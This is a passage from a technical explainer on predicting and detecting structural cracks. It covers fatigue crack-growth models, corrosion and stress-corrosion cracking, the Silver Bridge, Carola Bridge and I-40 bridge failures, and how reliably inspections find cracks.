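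This matters because many real cracks start out that small. *The Lead Crack Concept 30 Years On* (Molent, Barter and Wanhill, 2023) reports that the typical starting flaw in the high-strength aluminium of combat aircraft is equivalent to a fatigue crack about 0.01 mm deep. Conventional growth models need data from small cracks to make good predictions from that size, and such data are only now becoming available. However, DeBartolo and Hillberry (2004) predicted fatigue lives in a common aircraft aluminium, 2024-T3, to within a factor of two of test results without using a threshold. That is respectable for a fatigue calculation, but an error of that size would use up the entire margin in a rule that allows two inspection periods. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* explains that the required growth period is longer than the inspection interval to cover uncertainties that the analysis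 and laboratory tests may have missed.

An occasional high load can slow a crack by stretching the metal ahead of it, which the surrounding metal then squeezes. The crack grows slowly until it has passed through this squeezed zone. The same squeezing protected the window corners of de Havilland's Comet test section.

The Air Force saw the effect in two fatigue tests of the KC-135, a tanker related to the Boeing 707. According to Lincoln, the 1962 test applied 90% of limit load every 200 flights, and inspectors found 367 cracks. The 1972 test applied 62% of limit load at the same interval, and cracks appeared earlier and inspectors found 1,060. Lincoln attributes the difference to slower crack growth after the larger overloads.

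The later test also represented the Air Force's actual flying better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the high loads. The wings failed at almost the same age, 55,080 test hours in 1962 and 55,505 in 1972. This may be because the high loads that slowed the cracks in the first test also broke the wing while its cracks were shorter.

Neither test predicted well when cracks would appear in service. The lower wing skins of fourteen KC-135s cracked suddenly at between 1,800 and 5,000 flight hours. Boeing had designed this skin for stresses about 50% higher than in the 707 and had used a less tough alloy. By the formulas above, 50% more stress cuts the critical crack size by more than half, even at equal toughness. With an exponent of 3, it also makes a crack of a given length grow 3.4 times as fast.

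A growth calculation also stops being valid when operators change how they use the aircraft. The Air Force's training command greatly changed how it flew the T-38 trainer without telling the maintenance engineers. They therefore left the inspection intervals unchanged, and a structural failure followed. With a growth exponent of 3, a 26% increase in the stress range doubles the growth rate.

Finally, the metal itself varies. In *The Statistical Nature of Fatigue Crack Propagation*, Virkler, Hillberry and Goel (1978) ran 68 identical crack-growth tests on 2024-T3. All the specimens came from one sheet, according to a later analysis of the data, *Predicting Crack Growth and Fatigue Life with Surrogate Models* (2020), but the number of cycles needed to reach the final crack length ranged from roughly 200,000 to 350,000. When Virkler and colleagues used the measured spread of growth rates to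 predict new growth curves, the predictions matched the specimens' average behaviour but not their scatter. This could happen if cracks grow consistently faster in some specimens than in others, because picking a rate at random for each step would average out those differences.

Crack growth rates also vary between sheets of the same alloy. Oldersma and Wanhill (1996), in *Variability of fatigue crack growth properties for 2024-T3 aluminium alloy*, compared several decades of tests and found significant differences between batches, about as large within one manufacturer as between manufacturers. Age also mattered, since cracks in a batch made before 1949 grew slightly faster when NASA researchers tested it in the 1980s than when others tested it in the 1960s. In ordinary air, cracks also grew slightly more per cycle when the load cycled more slowly. Laboratory machines often apply many cycles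 a second, while an airliner's cabin may take hours to complete one pressure cycle.

### A simpler rule for military aircraft

When m equals 2, the growth rate is proportional to the crack's length, so the crack grows exponentially. Each doubling in length then takes the same number of cycles, whereas in the illustrative panel each takes about 30% fewer than the one before. The idea predates the Paris law. A. K. Head published the first crack-growth equation in Australia in 1953, and N. E. Frost and D. S. Dugdale reported in 1958 that the logarithm of crack length increases linearly with the number of cycles.

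Australian defence researchers revived the idea after measuring the marks that successive loads had left on many broken parts. They concentrated on the "lead crack", the fastest-growing crack in an area, which will cause the first failure. Molent and colleagues report that lead cracks in military airframes start growing soon after the aircraft enters service and lengthen roughly exponentially, from a few thousandths of a millimetre to many millimetres. Their earlier report, *The Lead Crack Fatigue Lifing Framework*, set out the method for use on Royal Australian Air Force aircraft.

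The rule requires very little information. If a crack starts at 0.01 mm and becomes critical at about 10 mm, sizes the researchers consider typical of highly stressed parts of combat aircraft, it has to grow a thousandfold, or double about ten times. It will be only about 0.3 mm deep halfway through its life, and it will grow from 5 to 10 mm in just the last tenth.

In one F-111 wing test, a crack started from a machining tear 0.4 mm deep and had grown to 8.4 mm when the wing failed after 37,888 simulated hours. An exponential curve through those two points doubles about every 8,600 hours and closely fits the sizes measured in between. The fit is good evidence that growth was roughly exponential, but weaker evidence that the method can forecast a failure, because the crack size at failure was used to draw the curve.

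The rule may not hold if the crack enters thicker metal or a region with built-in stresses, if neighbouring parts take over some of its load, or if a very rare, very high load slows it. The published examples include only one or two selected cracks from each test. Of the two shown from a test of a C-130J transport, one followed the rule and the other grew slowly at first and slowed again when it was large. The researchers also acknowledge that theory doesn't fully explain why lead cracks at holes grow almost exponentially, since Y changes rapidly as a crack grows away from a hole and this should bend the curve.

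### How far off the predictions are

Recent work suggests that handbook values of C and m can be a poor guide to a particular structure. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics*, Jia, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) fitted the Paris law to NASA crack measurements from six riveted-type aluminium joints. They then predicted the remaining life of a seventh, updating the forecast with its early measurements. The seventh joint lasted another 4,001 cycles, close to the average of their forecast.

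They then repeated the calculation, starting from published values for the same alloy, including an exponent of about 2.89. The forecast of crack length had wider error bounds, but some of the measurements still fell outside them. The true remaining life was near the top of the predicted range, so the forecast based on published values mostly predicted failure too early, which is safer than predicting it too late.

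Jia and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 2.1 to the six specimens and about 1.8 to the seventh. The alloy itself may not be so unusual. Their formula for ΔK omits the geometry factor Y, although the specimens were joints, so the fitted exponent probably includes some of the effect of geometry. If so, it is useful for predicting crack growth in similar joints but could mislead anyone who applied it to a different part.

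Machine learning can speed up these calculations, but a model can be no more accurate than the fatigue lives used to train it. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, a project with Airbus Defence and Space, Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to estimate fatigue life at 38 places on the wing of a military aircraft. On missions held back from training, the median error was 3.6% and the worst was 425%. The large errors were mostly for lives above a million flights, which no aircraft will reach. For lives between a thousand and a million flights, the worst error was under 18%.

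However, the test compared the networks' predictions with lives that engineers had calculated by the conventional method, so the errors measure only how closely the networks match that method and don't include the method's own errors. The networks also predict only the number of flights until a detectable crack appears, not how it grows afterwards.

Models of crack growth need measurements of real cracks, which are slow to collect. Melching, Dömling and colleagues (2026), in *Annotated digital image correlation displacement fields from fatigue crack growth experiments*, released a dataset for training such models, made by photographing how the surface of aerospace aluminium deforms around a crack. It contains 70,352 labelled samples derived from 8,794 distinct measurements in eight experiments. That may be plenty for training a model to locate a crack tip, but eight experiments on several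 alloys provide little information about how much specimens differ.

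## When corrosion drives the damage: the Silver Bridge and hidden steel

The growth calculations so far measure a crack's life in load cycles. Corrosion depends on time, moisture and chemistry, so a count of flights or vehicles no longer predicts how long a part will last. Corrosion damages structures in three main ways: general loss of metal, corrosion fatigue and stress corrosion cracking.

### What sets the pace

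The rate of general metal loss depends mainly on how long the metal stays wet and what the water contains. Suppose a steel plate 10 mm thick loses 0.1 mm a year. After 20 years it is 8 mm thick, and the same load causes 25% more stress. A fatigue crack that follows the Paris law with an exponent of 3 would then grow nearly twice as fast as a crack of the same length in the original plate. A prediction based on the original thickness would underestimate this growth even if the count of load cycles were correct.

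Corrosion fatigue is crack growth under repeated loads in a corrosive environment. A simple model adds two terms:

growth per cycle = fatigue growth per cycle + (corrosion growth per second × seconds per cycle)

Suppose fatigue lengthens a crack by 10⁻⁸ metres per cycle and corrosion lengthens it by 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. In a laboratory machine running at ten cycles a second, corrosion adds 0.1% to the growth. If each cycle lasts 1,000 seconds, the crack grows eleven times as fast as it would from fatigue alone. A quick test in salt water can therefore make the salt look harmless even when it would greatly shorten the life of a slowly loaded structure.

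According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Stress Corrosion Susceptibility of Highway Bridge Construction Steels* (1976), stress corrosion cracking requires only a steel susceptible to cracking in its environment and a stress above some minimum, so it can occur without load cycles. Once a crack exists, engineers express that minimum as a threshold stress intensity, K_ISCC, below which the crack hardly grows. Above K_ISCC, the growth rate typically rises steeply and then levels off because it is limited by the speed of chemical reactions at the crack tip.

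The formula for critical crack size also gives the size at which a crack starts to grow by stress corrosion, if K_ISCC replaces the toughness. For a part under a steady stress of 300 MPa, with Y equal to 1, a K_ISCC of 20 MPa√m and a toughness of 60 MPa√m, this growth starts at a half-length of about 1.4 mm and the crack becomes critical at about 12.7 mm. Growing from the first size to the second takes about eleven years at 1 mm a year, or about one year at 10 mm a year.

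The threshold depends on the steel as well as the environment. In Materials Performance's *Roundtable Q & A* (2015), specialists discussing the rods of San Francisco's Bay Bridge note that harder steel has a lower threshold. Hardening a steel to strengthen it can therefore make it less safe in a damp joint.

The growth rate is harder to determine because the chemistry inside a crack or joint may differ from that of the air outside. Federal Highway Administration researchers tested bridge steels in salt water and in solutions of nitrates, sulphur dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. They first used solutions much stronger than a bridge would be exposed to, to find out which steels were susceptible, and later diluted some of them to better match real conditions. When rust from a California bridge turned out to contain calcium sulphate, they added a calcium sulphate solution. They also left specimens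 on working bridges, because laboratory tests include only the chemicals that researchers think to add.

### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge, named for its aluminium paint, opened in 1928 and carried US Highway 35 over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. According to the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge*, the original design had wire cables, but a chain of steel eyebars was cheaper. An eyebar is a long flat bar with a hole, or eye, at each end. Each link of the chain had only two eyebars side by side, each 2 inches thick and 12 inches wide, and a steel pin 11 inches across joined each pair to the next.

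At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, during rush hour, one eye of eyebar 330 broke. According to *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, the lower side of the eye snapped first and the upper side then tore apart. The remaining bar slipped off the pin, severing the chain on the north side of the bridge. The towers stood on rockers and needed the chains to hold them upright, so they toppled too. All three suspended spans fell within about a minute, taking 31 of the 37 vehicles on the bridge with them. Forty-six people died and nine were injured.

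Salvage crews laid the wreckage out on a 25-acre site downstream, as investigators do after an air crash. *Reassembly of Point Pleasant Bridge* (Wiles and Nishanian, 1970) reports that they dredged three times for the pin from the broken joint but never found it. They recovered both pieces of the broken eye. John Bennett, a metallurgist at the National Bureau of Standards, had already visited the site in January 1968 and judged that eyebar 330 had almost certainly broken first.

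Bennett's *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material from the Point Pleasant Bridge* describes how the two sides of the eye broke differently. On the upper side, the steel had bent and stretched before tearing. The lower side had broken so abruptly that much of the paint was intact to within a sixteenth of an inch of the fracture. Loose red rust covered most of the break, but a small fan-shaped patch at the edge of the hole, about 0.11 inches (2.8 mm) deep, was covered in tightly bonded dark grey oxide, which forms where little air or moisture gets in. Bennett concluded that the patch was a crack that had existed for some time before the collapse. A smaller one lay just below it.

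Investigators disagreed somewhat about what had made the crack grow. The NTSB blamed stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue acting together. Bennett favoured stress corrosion, because the cracks began where corrosion was heavy and then branched and wandered, whereas fatigue cracks would probably have been straighter. Bennett thought the cracks would probably have formed even under a steady load. If that is right, engineers could not have usefully estimated the chain's life by counting the vehicles that crossed the bridge.

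Calendar age would also have been a poor guide. Bennett's team found numerous other cracks near the break, but none at the opposite end of the same bar, which was the same age and carried essentially the same tension. They found one small crack in the eye of the neighbouring bar at the broken joint. Even within a single hole, the original machining marks were still sharp after nearly forty years where the steel had pressed tightly against the pin, while corrosion had pitted the metal a short distance away.

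The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330* points to two local causes, water that could pool at the bottom of the eye and high built-in tension left in the bar by manufacturing. Hardness may also have mattered. The makers had quenched the bars in water, which hardened the steel near the faces more than in the middle. The cracks began close to the hardest layer, which fits the rule that harder steel has a lower cracking threshold. Bennett suggested another explanation, that the hardest metal could carry the highest local stress without yielding.

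### A crack too small to find

In *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, Bennett and Mindlin (1973) concluded that a stress-corrosion crack had grown an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) deep in 40 years. Because the local stress was high and the steel had little toughness, that was enough to start a fracture across the rest of the lower side of the eye, an area of 16 square inches.

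A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. The outer layers of similar bars yielded at about 590 MPa, and Bennett thought the stress at the edge of the hole may have been high enough to make the metal yield. At that stress, a half-round surface crack 3.2 mm deep, with Y of about 0.7, has a K of roughly 41 MPa√m. This is believable as the toughness of a brittle steel, and is about the same as the toughness assumed for the illustrative aluminium panel earlier. At half the stress, the critical depth would have been about 13 mm.

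Bennett's earlier report is less definite about when the crack became critical. Small side cracks, which usually accompany fast fracture, appeared only once the main crack was about 0.6 inches (15 mm) deep. Between an eighth of an inch and 0.6 inches, the main crack may have grown too quickly to gather much oxide but too slowly for fast fracture. Either way, an inspector would have had little or no time to find the larger crack.

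The bridge's steel was brittle in any weather. In part 2 of the metallurgical report, the National Bureau of Standards put the steel's nil-ductility temperature at 130°F (54°C) or higher. Below that temperature, steel with a small crack can break with almost no stretching, and West Virginia never gets that hot. People often blame the cold for the collapse, since the temperature was around 30°F (−1°C). Cold does make such steel more brittle, but a warmer December would probably have postponed the failure rather than prevented it.

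The state recorded inspections of the Silver Bridge in 1959, 1963, 1964 and 1965, spent about $30,000 on repairs after the 1965 inspection, and inspected the bridge twice more in the summer of 1967. The state's area maintenance engineer visited on 6 December, nine days before the collapse. But the crack was inside the joint, and the NTSB found that no inspection method then known could have detected it without taking the joint apart.

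The smallest detectable crack in the assembled joint was therefore larger than the critical size, so even daily inspections would have made no difference. The West Virginia Department of Transportation calls dismantling the joint a practical impossibility. The chain also allowed no adjustment after construction, so the bar would have been hard to replace even if someone had found the crack.

That left changes to the structure itself. Tougher steel would have withstood a larger crack, since critical crack size rises with the square of toughness, but inspectors would still have needed a way to see inside the joint. More bars in each link would have helped more. When one of two bars breaks, the load on the other doubles, and here the uneven pull also twisted the pin. With six bars, losing one raises the load on each of the others by only a fifth. The Open University argues that multiple eyebars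 make a chain bridge safer for this reason. Extra bars would not have fully solved the problem, though, because the neighbour of eyebar 330 had also started to crack.

Replacement was the remaining option. Bennett had found nothing unusual about the broken bar and warned that others with the same history might contain similar cracks. This mattered because the same engineer and contractor had built a twin bridge 75 miles upstream at St. Marys. The state closed that bridge after the collapse, and according to Sutphin's *Silver Bridge Collapse*, its suspended part was taken down in 1971. The disaster also led to national bridge inspection rules in the United States, although scheduled inspections would not have prevented it.

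Most other American bridges were in less danger from this type of cracking because, according to the Federal Highway Administration's study, their ordinary carbon steels are immune to stress corrosion. That narrowed the concern to stronger steels, including the high-strength wire inside prestressed concrete.

### How salt reaches steel in concrete

Concrete normally protects the steel inside it because its strong alkalinity lets the steel form a thin oxide film that almost stops corrosion. Chloride from sea spray or road salt can destroy the film. So can carbon dioxide, which slowly makes the concrete less alkaline.

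Engineers usually divide the damage into two stages, following a model that Kyösti Tuutti published in Sweden in 1982. In the initiation stage, chloride seeps into the concrete but the steel does not yet corrode. In the propagation stage, the steel rusts. Rust takes up more room than the metal it replaces, so it cracks the concrete, often after the bar has lost less than a tenth of a millimetre. The cracks let in more water and salt, which can speed up the corrosion.

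The usual estimate of the initiation time treats chloride as diffusing through sound concrete:

C = Cs × [1 − erf(x / (2√(Dt)))]

C is the chloride concentration at depth x after time t, Cs is the concentration at the surface, and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how easily chloride moves through the concrete. The error function, erf, is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Corrosion starts when C at the depth of the steel reaches a threshold.

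Suppose the steel is 50 mm deep, D is 10⁻¹² square metres per second, and corrosion starts when the concentration reaches 20% of the surface value. The formula then gives about 24 years. Changing one assumption at a time has large effects:

| Assumption changed | Years until corrosion starts |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Steel 35 mm deep instead of 50 mm | 12 |
| Diffusion coefficient twice as high | 12 |
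| Threshold at 10% of the surface value | 15 |
| Threshold at 40% of the surface value | 56 |

All these variations are realistic, and several may occur in one structure. The formula also assumes a constant amount of salt at the surface and no cracks. If a crack extends to the steel, salty water can reach the metal within days. The estimate is useful for comparing designs, such as those with different thicknesses of concrete over the steel, but much less useful for deciding when to inspect a particular bridge.

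The propagation stage is just as uneven. Steffen Marx, a professor of concrete structures at TU Dresden, wrote to Dresden's mayor that this kind of corrosion typically affects small areas badly and advances only where there is moisture (MKP, *Stellungnahme zu „Carolabrücke hätte längst gesperrt werden müssen!*, 2024). New waterproofing and drainage can therefore stop it. Inspectors also have a fair chance of seeing it in ordinary reinforced concrete, because rust stains the surface and pieces of concrete break away.

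Marx was writing about the Carola Bridge, part of which had collapsed two months earlier. Inspectors had found this kind of corrosion there and the city had been treating it, but a different kind caused the collapse.

### The Carola Bridge

The Carola Bridge opened in 1971 and carried traffic over the Elbe in Dresden on three parallel concrete decks, two for cars and one for trams. Concrete resists compression well but cracks easily under tension. The builders therefore ran bundles of 24 high-strength steel wires through ducts in each deck and stretched them to keep the concrete compressed. They then filled the ducts with mortar to protect the wires. Such wires stay under high tension for the life of the bridge, so one of the conditions for stress corrosion is always present.

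At 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024, part of the tram deck fell into the river. Nobody was hurt, but Bridgeweb reports that one of the night's last passenger trams had crossed about twenty minutes earlier.

The city commissioned an investigation from MKP, an engineering firm that Marx advises. MKP's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), the official expert report, attributes the partial collapse solely to hydrogen-induced stress corrosion cracking, which very probably began during construction. In acidic moisture, the corrosion reaction releases hydrogen, which enters the steel and makes it crack under tension.

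Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues, in *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, reconstruct how this happened. The builders only partly stretched some wire bundles in the roadway slab and left their ducts unfilled while they built the next part of the bridge. Warm, damp air probably condensed on the wires. East German rules allowed such wires to stay in unfilled ducts for up to ten days without special protection, but later tests showed that even brief wetting could start cracks in this type of steel. Investigators found mortar on a few of the broken wire ends, so those wires had snapped before or while the builders filled the ducts.

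The alkaline mortar then stopped the corrosion, but the cracks remained. For the next 53 years, repeated loading from trams and temperature changes extended them by fatigue. A fatigue calculation that assumed sound wires would have missed the starting cracks, and an estimate of how fast salt was getting in would have missed the fatigue. The city's engineers had calculated the wires' fatigue endurance and found no shortfall.

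By the time of the collapse, more than two-thirds of the wire bundles in the roadway slab had at most 20% of their steel intact at the failed section, above a river pier. Scheerer and colleagues suspect that a crossbeam had kept the deck up, possibly for a long time, by passing some of the deck's load to the neighbouring deck. After two unusually hot weeks, the air cooled sharply on the night of the collapse. The top of the deck shrank while the river still warmed the underside. This bent the deck upwards and put more load on the damaged wires. Passing trams then pushed the deck back down. More wires broke, the crossbeam's support tore off, and the deck fell.

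### What monitoring could have shown

Engineers had known since the late 1990s that this steel was vulnerable, and a federal guideline listed it as such in 2011. German practice relied on visible cracks in the concrete as a warning, because they should open as wires broke, long before a collapse. A 1996 calculation showed that the Carola Bridge would behave this way.

Cracks in the roadway slab of Dresden's Carolabrücke did not reveal the loss of steel wires. Inspectors recorded cracks across the slab in 2000, but Marx's *Carolabrücke in Dresden* (2025) reports that they were less than 0.2 mm wide and did not change noticeably over time. The section contained so much steel that losing individual wires barely stretched it, and the crossbeam further hid the loss. MKP's interim report, *Vorläufige Erkenntnisse zur Ursache und Hergang des Teileinsturzes der Carolabrücke* (2024), estimates that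 the cracks would have stayed below the permitted widths even immediately before failure.

Measuring the deck's movement did not reveal the damage either. By 1993 a joint over the river had sunk by about 30 cm. Engineers reasonably attributed this to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under constant load, because they had expected creep to cause a large sag. Temperature changes also moved the joint by as much as 65 mm within a day and a half, and a tram pushed it down by up to 12 mm, so a small extra movement from broken wires would have been hard to notice. The city had measured the gap at this joint since 2004, but Scheerer and colleagues now consider those measurements unsuitable for detecting an approaching failure.

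Magnetic testing can locate broken wires without opening the concrete. After the Carola Bridge collapse, specialists tried it on the surviving decks after removing the asphalt to get the probe closer. Even then, it could detect damage only where at least a fifth of the wires at one cross-section had broken, or about five in a bundle of 24. Engineers opened three suspicious places and found broken wires at two, but also found breaks where the test had shown nothing. The test would therefore have been useful before 2024, when many bundles were in very bad condition, though finding no breaks would not have proved that a bundle was sound.

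Acoustic monitoring uses sensors to pick up the sound of a wire snapping. In the letter, Marx calls it the only way to detect this damage and assess it reliably. Engineers fitted it to the surviving decks, and in early 2025 it recorded more wires breaking, which made demolition more urgent.

The official report concludes that the city broke no rules and that the usual methods could not have found the damage. The evidence supports that, but acoustic monitoring was also available, although bridge owners seldom used it. Inspectors had also seen some cracks running parallel to the wires and never investigated them, though similar cracks on other German bridges had been signs of serious wire damage. Before the collapse, engineers had considered opening the ducts to examine the wires but decided that the harm would outweigh what they might learn.

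If engineers had installed acoustic sensors in 2011, when the steel went on the federal list, the sensors would probably have recorded wires breaking in the tram deck. But sensors detect only breaks that happen while they are running, and some of the deck's wires had snapped before the bridge opened. Engineers would still have had to open some of the ducts to judge how much strength was left.

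## How reliably inspections find cracks

The usual inspections of the Carola Bridge could not have revealed its broken wires. Even a method that can detect the type of damage misses some cracks, especially small ones. Engineers therefore measure a method's probability of detection, the chance that it finds a crack of a given size.

### How a detection curve is made

Researchers prepare specimens with cracks of known size and mix them with a larger number of sound ones, so that inspectors can't score well by guessing. Several inspectors examine the specimens in realistic conditions, and the researchers record a hit or a miss for every crack. US military guidance calls for at least 60 flaws in such a trial, according to Air Force researcher Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (2023). Realistic cracks are expensive to make, so these trials are fairly rare.

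The researchers then fit a smooth curve to the hits and misses. A common form uses the odds of detection, meaning the chance of finding the crack divided by the chance of missing it:

odds = (a/a₅₀)^b

Here a is the crack length, a₅₀ is the length at which inspectors find half the cracks, and b sets the steepness of the curve. The odds of detection are 1 at a₅₀ and 9 at the length where inspectors find 90% of cracks. If that length is twice a₅₀, b is about 3.2. If it is five times a₅₀, b is only about 1.4, and inspectors will miss a fair number of long cracks.

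Another group of inspectors would produce a somewhat different curve. Aviation's usual standard of 90% detection with 95% confidence allows for this by using a slightly larger crack size than the fitted curve gives. As a simple example of 95% confidence, an inspector with a true 90% chance of finding cracks of a certain size would find 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. Such a run therefore gives 95% confidence that the chance is at least 90%. Showing a 99% chance with the same confidence would take 299 hits in a row.

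That cost is the main reason for the 90% standard. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* (NDI stands for nondestructive inspection) describes the choice as rather arbitrary and says that nobody is really interested in a crack length that inspectors find only 90% of the time. The figure also doesn't show how many cracks will remain after an inspection, because that depends on how many there were before it. If a fleet has 100 cracks of that size, inspectors will miss about ten, but if it has only one, they will probably find it.

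For safety, the largest crack an inspection might miss matters more than the smallest it can find, because the largest needs the least further growth to become critical. An instrument that sometimes finds a 0.5 mm crack gives little protection if it also occasionally misses a 20 mm one.

### What each method can see

Visual inspection finds cracks that are in plain view and open enough to notice. In a penetrant inspection, the inspector spreads a fluorescent liquid over the part, wipes it off, and looks under ultraviolet light for liquid seeping back out of cracks. This method works on most materials, but only if the crack reaches the surface and no paint covers it. Magnetic particle inspection also finds cracks just below the surface, but only in magnetic metals such as most steels.

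In eddy-current inspection, a small coil creates circulating electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them. This method works through thin paint but only finds cracks at or near the surface. Ultrasonic inspection can find cracks deep inside a part if they lie at an angle that reflects the sound back to the probe.

The Air Force publishes two sets of crack sizes for these methods. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* gives approximate lower limits, which well-trained inspectors can reach on some structures in good working conditions. *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), gives the sizes engineers should assume for aircraft in service if they have no better data.

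| Method | Best case (mm) | Assumed in service (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | not listed | more than 51 |
| Fluorescent penetrant | 1.9–2.5 | 2.5–6.4 |
| Magnetic particle | 0.25–0.5 | 6.4 |
| Eddy current, hand-held probe on a flat surface | 0.8–1.0 | 6.4 |
| Eddy current, rotating probe in a bolt hole | not listed | 1.3 |
| Ultrasonic | 0.8–1.6 (width of a drilled test hole) | set case by case |

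Manual magnetic particle inspection has the smallest best-case detectable crack size, but its in-service size is at least 12 times as large. The in-service sizes assume good access and suitable surface preparation. Engineers may multiply them by up to two where access is poor or the part has a complicated shape.

The visual figure of 51 mm, or two inches, is a convention more than a measurement. AFGROW's *In-Service Inspection Damage Assumptions* traces it to large transport aircraft that engineers inspected during fatigue tests and later took apart, but the 2018 bulletin states that nobody has formally evaluated visual inspection. The Air Force accepts visual inspection for finding a completely broken member in a fail-safe design, but not as the main method for safety-critical structure that relies on slow crack growth. A crack in such structure can become critical before a visual inspection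 could be counted on to find it. In the illustrative aluminium panel, this happens at about 40 mm from tip to tip.

Some treatments that slow cracks also make them harder to detect. Manufacturers often cold-work fastener holes to get the protection that de Havilland's Comet test section got by accident. The squeezed metal presses the faces of a crack together, so ultrasound passes straight through. By the bulletin's formula, ultrasonic inspection may miss cracks within about 3 mm of the edge of a typical cold-worked hole half an inch (12.7 mm) across.

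### Thirty inspectors and seventy cracks

Bridge inspectors rely mostly on their eyes. For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built a mock highway bridge at Purdue University in Indiana to test how well this works. They hung steel specimens about 25 feet up, so that inspectors had to work from a swaying lift, and added a wooden deck for shade and braces as obstructions. Thirty working inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms each examined 147 painted specimens containing 70 cracks, between half an inch and 5⅜ inches (13 to 137 mm) long. Each inspection took just over four hours on average.

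The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst 22. Inspectors found 1-inch (25 mm) cracks half the time, and the fitted curve reached 90% detection only at 5½ inches (140 mm), slightly longer than any crack in the test. The results were too scattered to put a 95% confidence limit on that length. Three inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones. Leaving them out reduced the length for 90% detection to 4½ inches (114 mm).

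Inspectors also reported cracks where the researchers knew of none. Each inspector made 90 of these false calls on average, ranging from 14 to 268. False calls cost money because someone has to follow them up. Inspectors who made more of them did not find more real cracks.

Inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find a crack at a rivet hole than one of the same length at a weld or in a bent web plate. Each extra inch of length also raised the chance of detection by about 16 points. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with a wire instead of growing them by fatigue, which may have made them easier to see. Since 17 of the 24 shortest cracks were at rivet holes, the overall curve probably overstates how well inspectors find short fatigue cracks.

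Inspectors' backgrounds explained little of the difference in their scores. Those who took longer scored about four percentage points higher for each extra hour, and those who had taken more training courses also did somewhat better. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, by about 0.2 points for each year in the job. Eyesight made no difference, but nearly everyone's was good. Many inspectors said they had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers. Campbell and colleagues recommend a practical exam for inspectors. One pass mark they discuss, finding 70% of the cracks, is above the average score in their study.

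Eleven inspectors looked for cracks from the ground and found 4% of them on average, although some were not visible from there.

The Federal Highway Administration's earlier *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reported much worse results for close-up inspection. In that study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. On one bridge, all 42 inspectors noted that the paint was failing, but only three found a crack that the researchers had planted in a weld, and only two noticed a missing rivet head. On another bridge, the inspectors examined seven cracked welds and reported the cracks 3.9% of the time.

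The 3.9% and 65% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different cracks. Part of the gap probably comes from what the inspectors were looking for. At Purdue, they knew that any specimen might be cracked and that their only task was to find cracks. In the federal study, they inspected whole bridges for every kind of damage. Those who found weld cracks in that study tended to get closer to the welds, look from several angles, use a flashlight and be comfortable with heights. They also inspected fewer bridges a year than average.

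### The Interstate 40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. In each of its two main spans, long steel box girders called ties hold the ends of the arches together, much as a string holds a bow. On 11 May 2021, inspectors from Michael Baker International were examining the cables when they noticed that one tie had partly broken. The two state transportation departments closed the bridge until August.

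*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021), the official investigation, traced the break to two weld repairs made in the factory about fifty years earlier. Hydrogen had cracked both, probably within hours of welding. One crack was 27 mm deep and 171 mm long. The other was 203 mm long and went almost all the way through a 35 mm plate. Both were on the inner face of the hollow girder and were not visible from outside.

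In 1982 Tennessee's transportation department had checked this weld with ultrasound. The inspector recorded one small flaw, took it for harmless slag, and passed the weld. When the investigators cut the weld open, they found that the flaw was a crack 2.4 mm deep and 4 mm long. The 1982 inspection had also missed two far larger cracks a short distance away.

The investigators found no sign of fatigue, so a crack-growth calculation based on traffic would not have predicted the break. The cracks stayed the same size for years and then extended in three sudden jumps, probably when cold weather and heavy traffic together put unusually high tension on the tie. The steel was tough enough to stop the crack each time. By May 2021 the stress in the remaining metal, not counting traffic, had more than doubled, from about 40,000 to 88,000 pounds per square inch. In tests, the plates yielded at 110,000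 or more.

The crack's second jump broke through to the outside, where an inspector could have seen it. A kayaker's 2016 photograph appears to show it. According to the Evening Times' *Bridge crack study concluded*, one team leader from Arkansas's transportation department apparently missed it in five annual inspections. The department fired the team leader and now rotates its inspectors at least every other year.

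### Why a second look may add little

If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding a crack, and the inspections are independent, two of them miss it 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Three miss it 0.1% of the time. Even the Purdue average of 65% looks respectable after repetition:

| Chance of detection at each inspection | Missed after one | After two | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
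| 65% | 35% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

On these figures, five misses in a row at Memphis would have been very unlikely. But the case became known only because inspectors had missed the crack, so on its own it is weak evidence that inspections are not independent. The Purdue results are better evidence, and they show that some cracks are much harder to find than their length suggests. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them 3¼ inches (83 mm) long. The fitted curve would give a crack that long roughly an 80% chance of being found at each inspection, so the chance of 30 independent misses would be practically zero.

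Suppose an inspection finds 90 of 100 cracks, and five of the ten it misses are in places where the method cannot detect them. A second inspection by the same method will find nearly all of the other five, leaving about 5% of the cracks undetected. Further inspections by this method will hardly reduce that number. If each inspection instead had an independent 10% chance of missing any crack, only about 1% would remain after two.

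Repeated inspections share blind spots for several reasons:

- **Access.** If a crack is inside a closed box or behind another part, every inspector who looks from outside will miss it.
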